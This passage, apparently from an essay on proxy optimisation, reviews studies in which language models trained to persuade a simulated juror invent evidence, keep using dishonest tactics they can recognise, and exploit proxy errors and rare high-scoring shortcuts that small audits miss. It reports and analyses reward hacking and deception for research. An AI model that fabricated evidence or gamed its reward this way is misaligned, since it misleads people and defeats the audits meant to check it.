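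Hackenburg and colleagues also provide some evidence about the premise. They told one model to use invented information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Falsehood therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasion. But this shows the value of accuracy only in conversations full of claims. Estimating the interaction would also require the same comparison in conversations with few claims.

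*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the omitted attribute throughout training. The models acted as prosecutors in 1,221 historical London trials and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the auditing model could check whether a claim had any support in it.

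After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model also invented evidence more often when the training task was harder, in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training with a sceptical one.

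The number of turns and the supply of true evidence were both fixed here. A prosecutor who has used all the true evidence can add a new claim only by inventing it. The rise in fabrication could therefore come from this limit even if true evidence and persuasive effort are complements, just as y fell on a fixed budget despite complementarity. An experimenter could check this by giving some prosecutors more true evidence.

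Wei and colleagues also looked at why training favoured these tactics. Across 8,800 games, they correlated the use of each of 42 tactics with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Invented evidence and misrepresentation had some of the strongest positive associations, but so did honest tactics such as logical appeal. This partly examines the premise, because it relates tactics to the score itself. But it treats the tactics one at a time, and complementarity depends on pairs, such as whether a logical appeal raises the score more when used with true evidence than with invented evidence.

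In another version, the reward included a penalty for each dishonest or coercive tactic. These tactics became about 55% less common after 200 steps, and persuasion improved much less. But the same model played the juror, detected the tactics and set the penalties. Because its verdicts were part of the reward, they were no longer an independent audit, and the lower count could partly reflect tactics that it failed to recognise. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise invented claims. The models became nearly perfect at this but used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before, so an optimiser can detect an attribute without giving it any weight.

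Some experiments find no clear effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model deceived in 21% of cases before training, 23–25% after training towards business goals and 17–18% after training towards honesty. The estimated reductions from honesty training were 3 and 4 points, but the uncertainty intervals ran from about −20 to more than +10, so it is unclear whether honesty training reduced or increased deception.

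Removing the reward for using a resource does not hold its use constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, which often produce longer answers. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent quality from falling under strong optimisation and may have made the fall worse. To find out whether length causes the fall, an experimenter would have to make every model answer in the same number of words.

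### From weak pressure to strong pressure

A result at a low weight does not establish what happens at a high one. Suppose the gold score follows Gao and colleagues' curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2. The score gains 0.45 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.8 at a distance of 1. A straight line through these points predicts a gain of 3.6 at a distance of 5, but the curve gives zero.

A well-chosen curve can do better. Gao and colleagues chose theirs using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This extrapolation is shorter than it seems, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Over that range, the divergence rose from about 6 to about 10, and the distance d rose by only 30%. The success is also specific to one method, since reinforcement learning followed a different curve. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare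 the pressure that different methods apply.

A short distance from the starting point does not guarantee safety either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can already be badly wrong near that point, and an optimiser can exploit the error by producing more of the answers it affects. If the error is heavy-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can be enough to reach a very high score. The theorem about omitted attributes does not establish a safe distance because, as Neth notes, it gives no rate at which the optimiser approaches the limit.

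Rare shortcuts are especially hard to find when pressure is low. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that earns the highest score and lacks the attribute. If a system picks the best of 4 answers, about 0.4% of its choices use the trick, and an audit of 300 choices has a 30% chance of finding none. If it picks the best of 1,000, the share is 63%. An audit that finds no tricks at low pressure is falsely reassuring, as is the record of a researcher who has not yet begun to split single studies into several papers.

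*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide, but notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce what people value. For selection, an investigator can do this before the system goes into use by generating a very large pool of answers and auditing those with the highest scores. In the example, the top scorer among 10,000 answers almost certainly uses the trick, so a handful of expert judgments would reveal it. Training is harder to check in advance because it can lead a model to produce answers that the original model would almost never give. For training, the investigator has to raise the weight in steps, audit a new random sample at each step, and make no claim about weights above the highest one audited.
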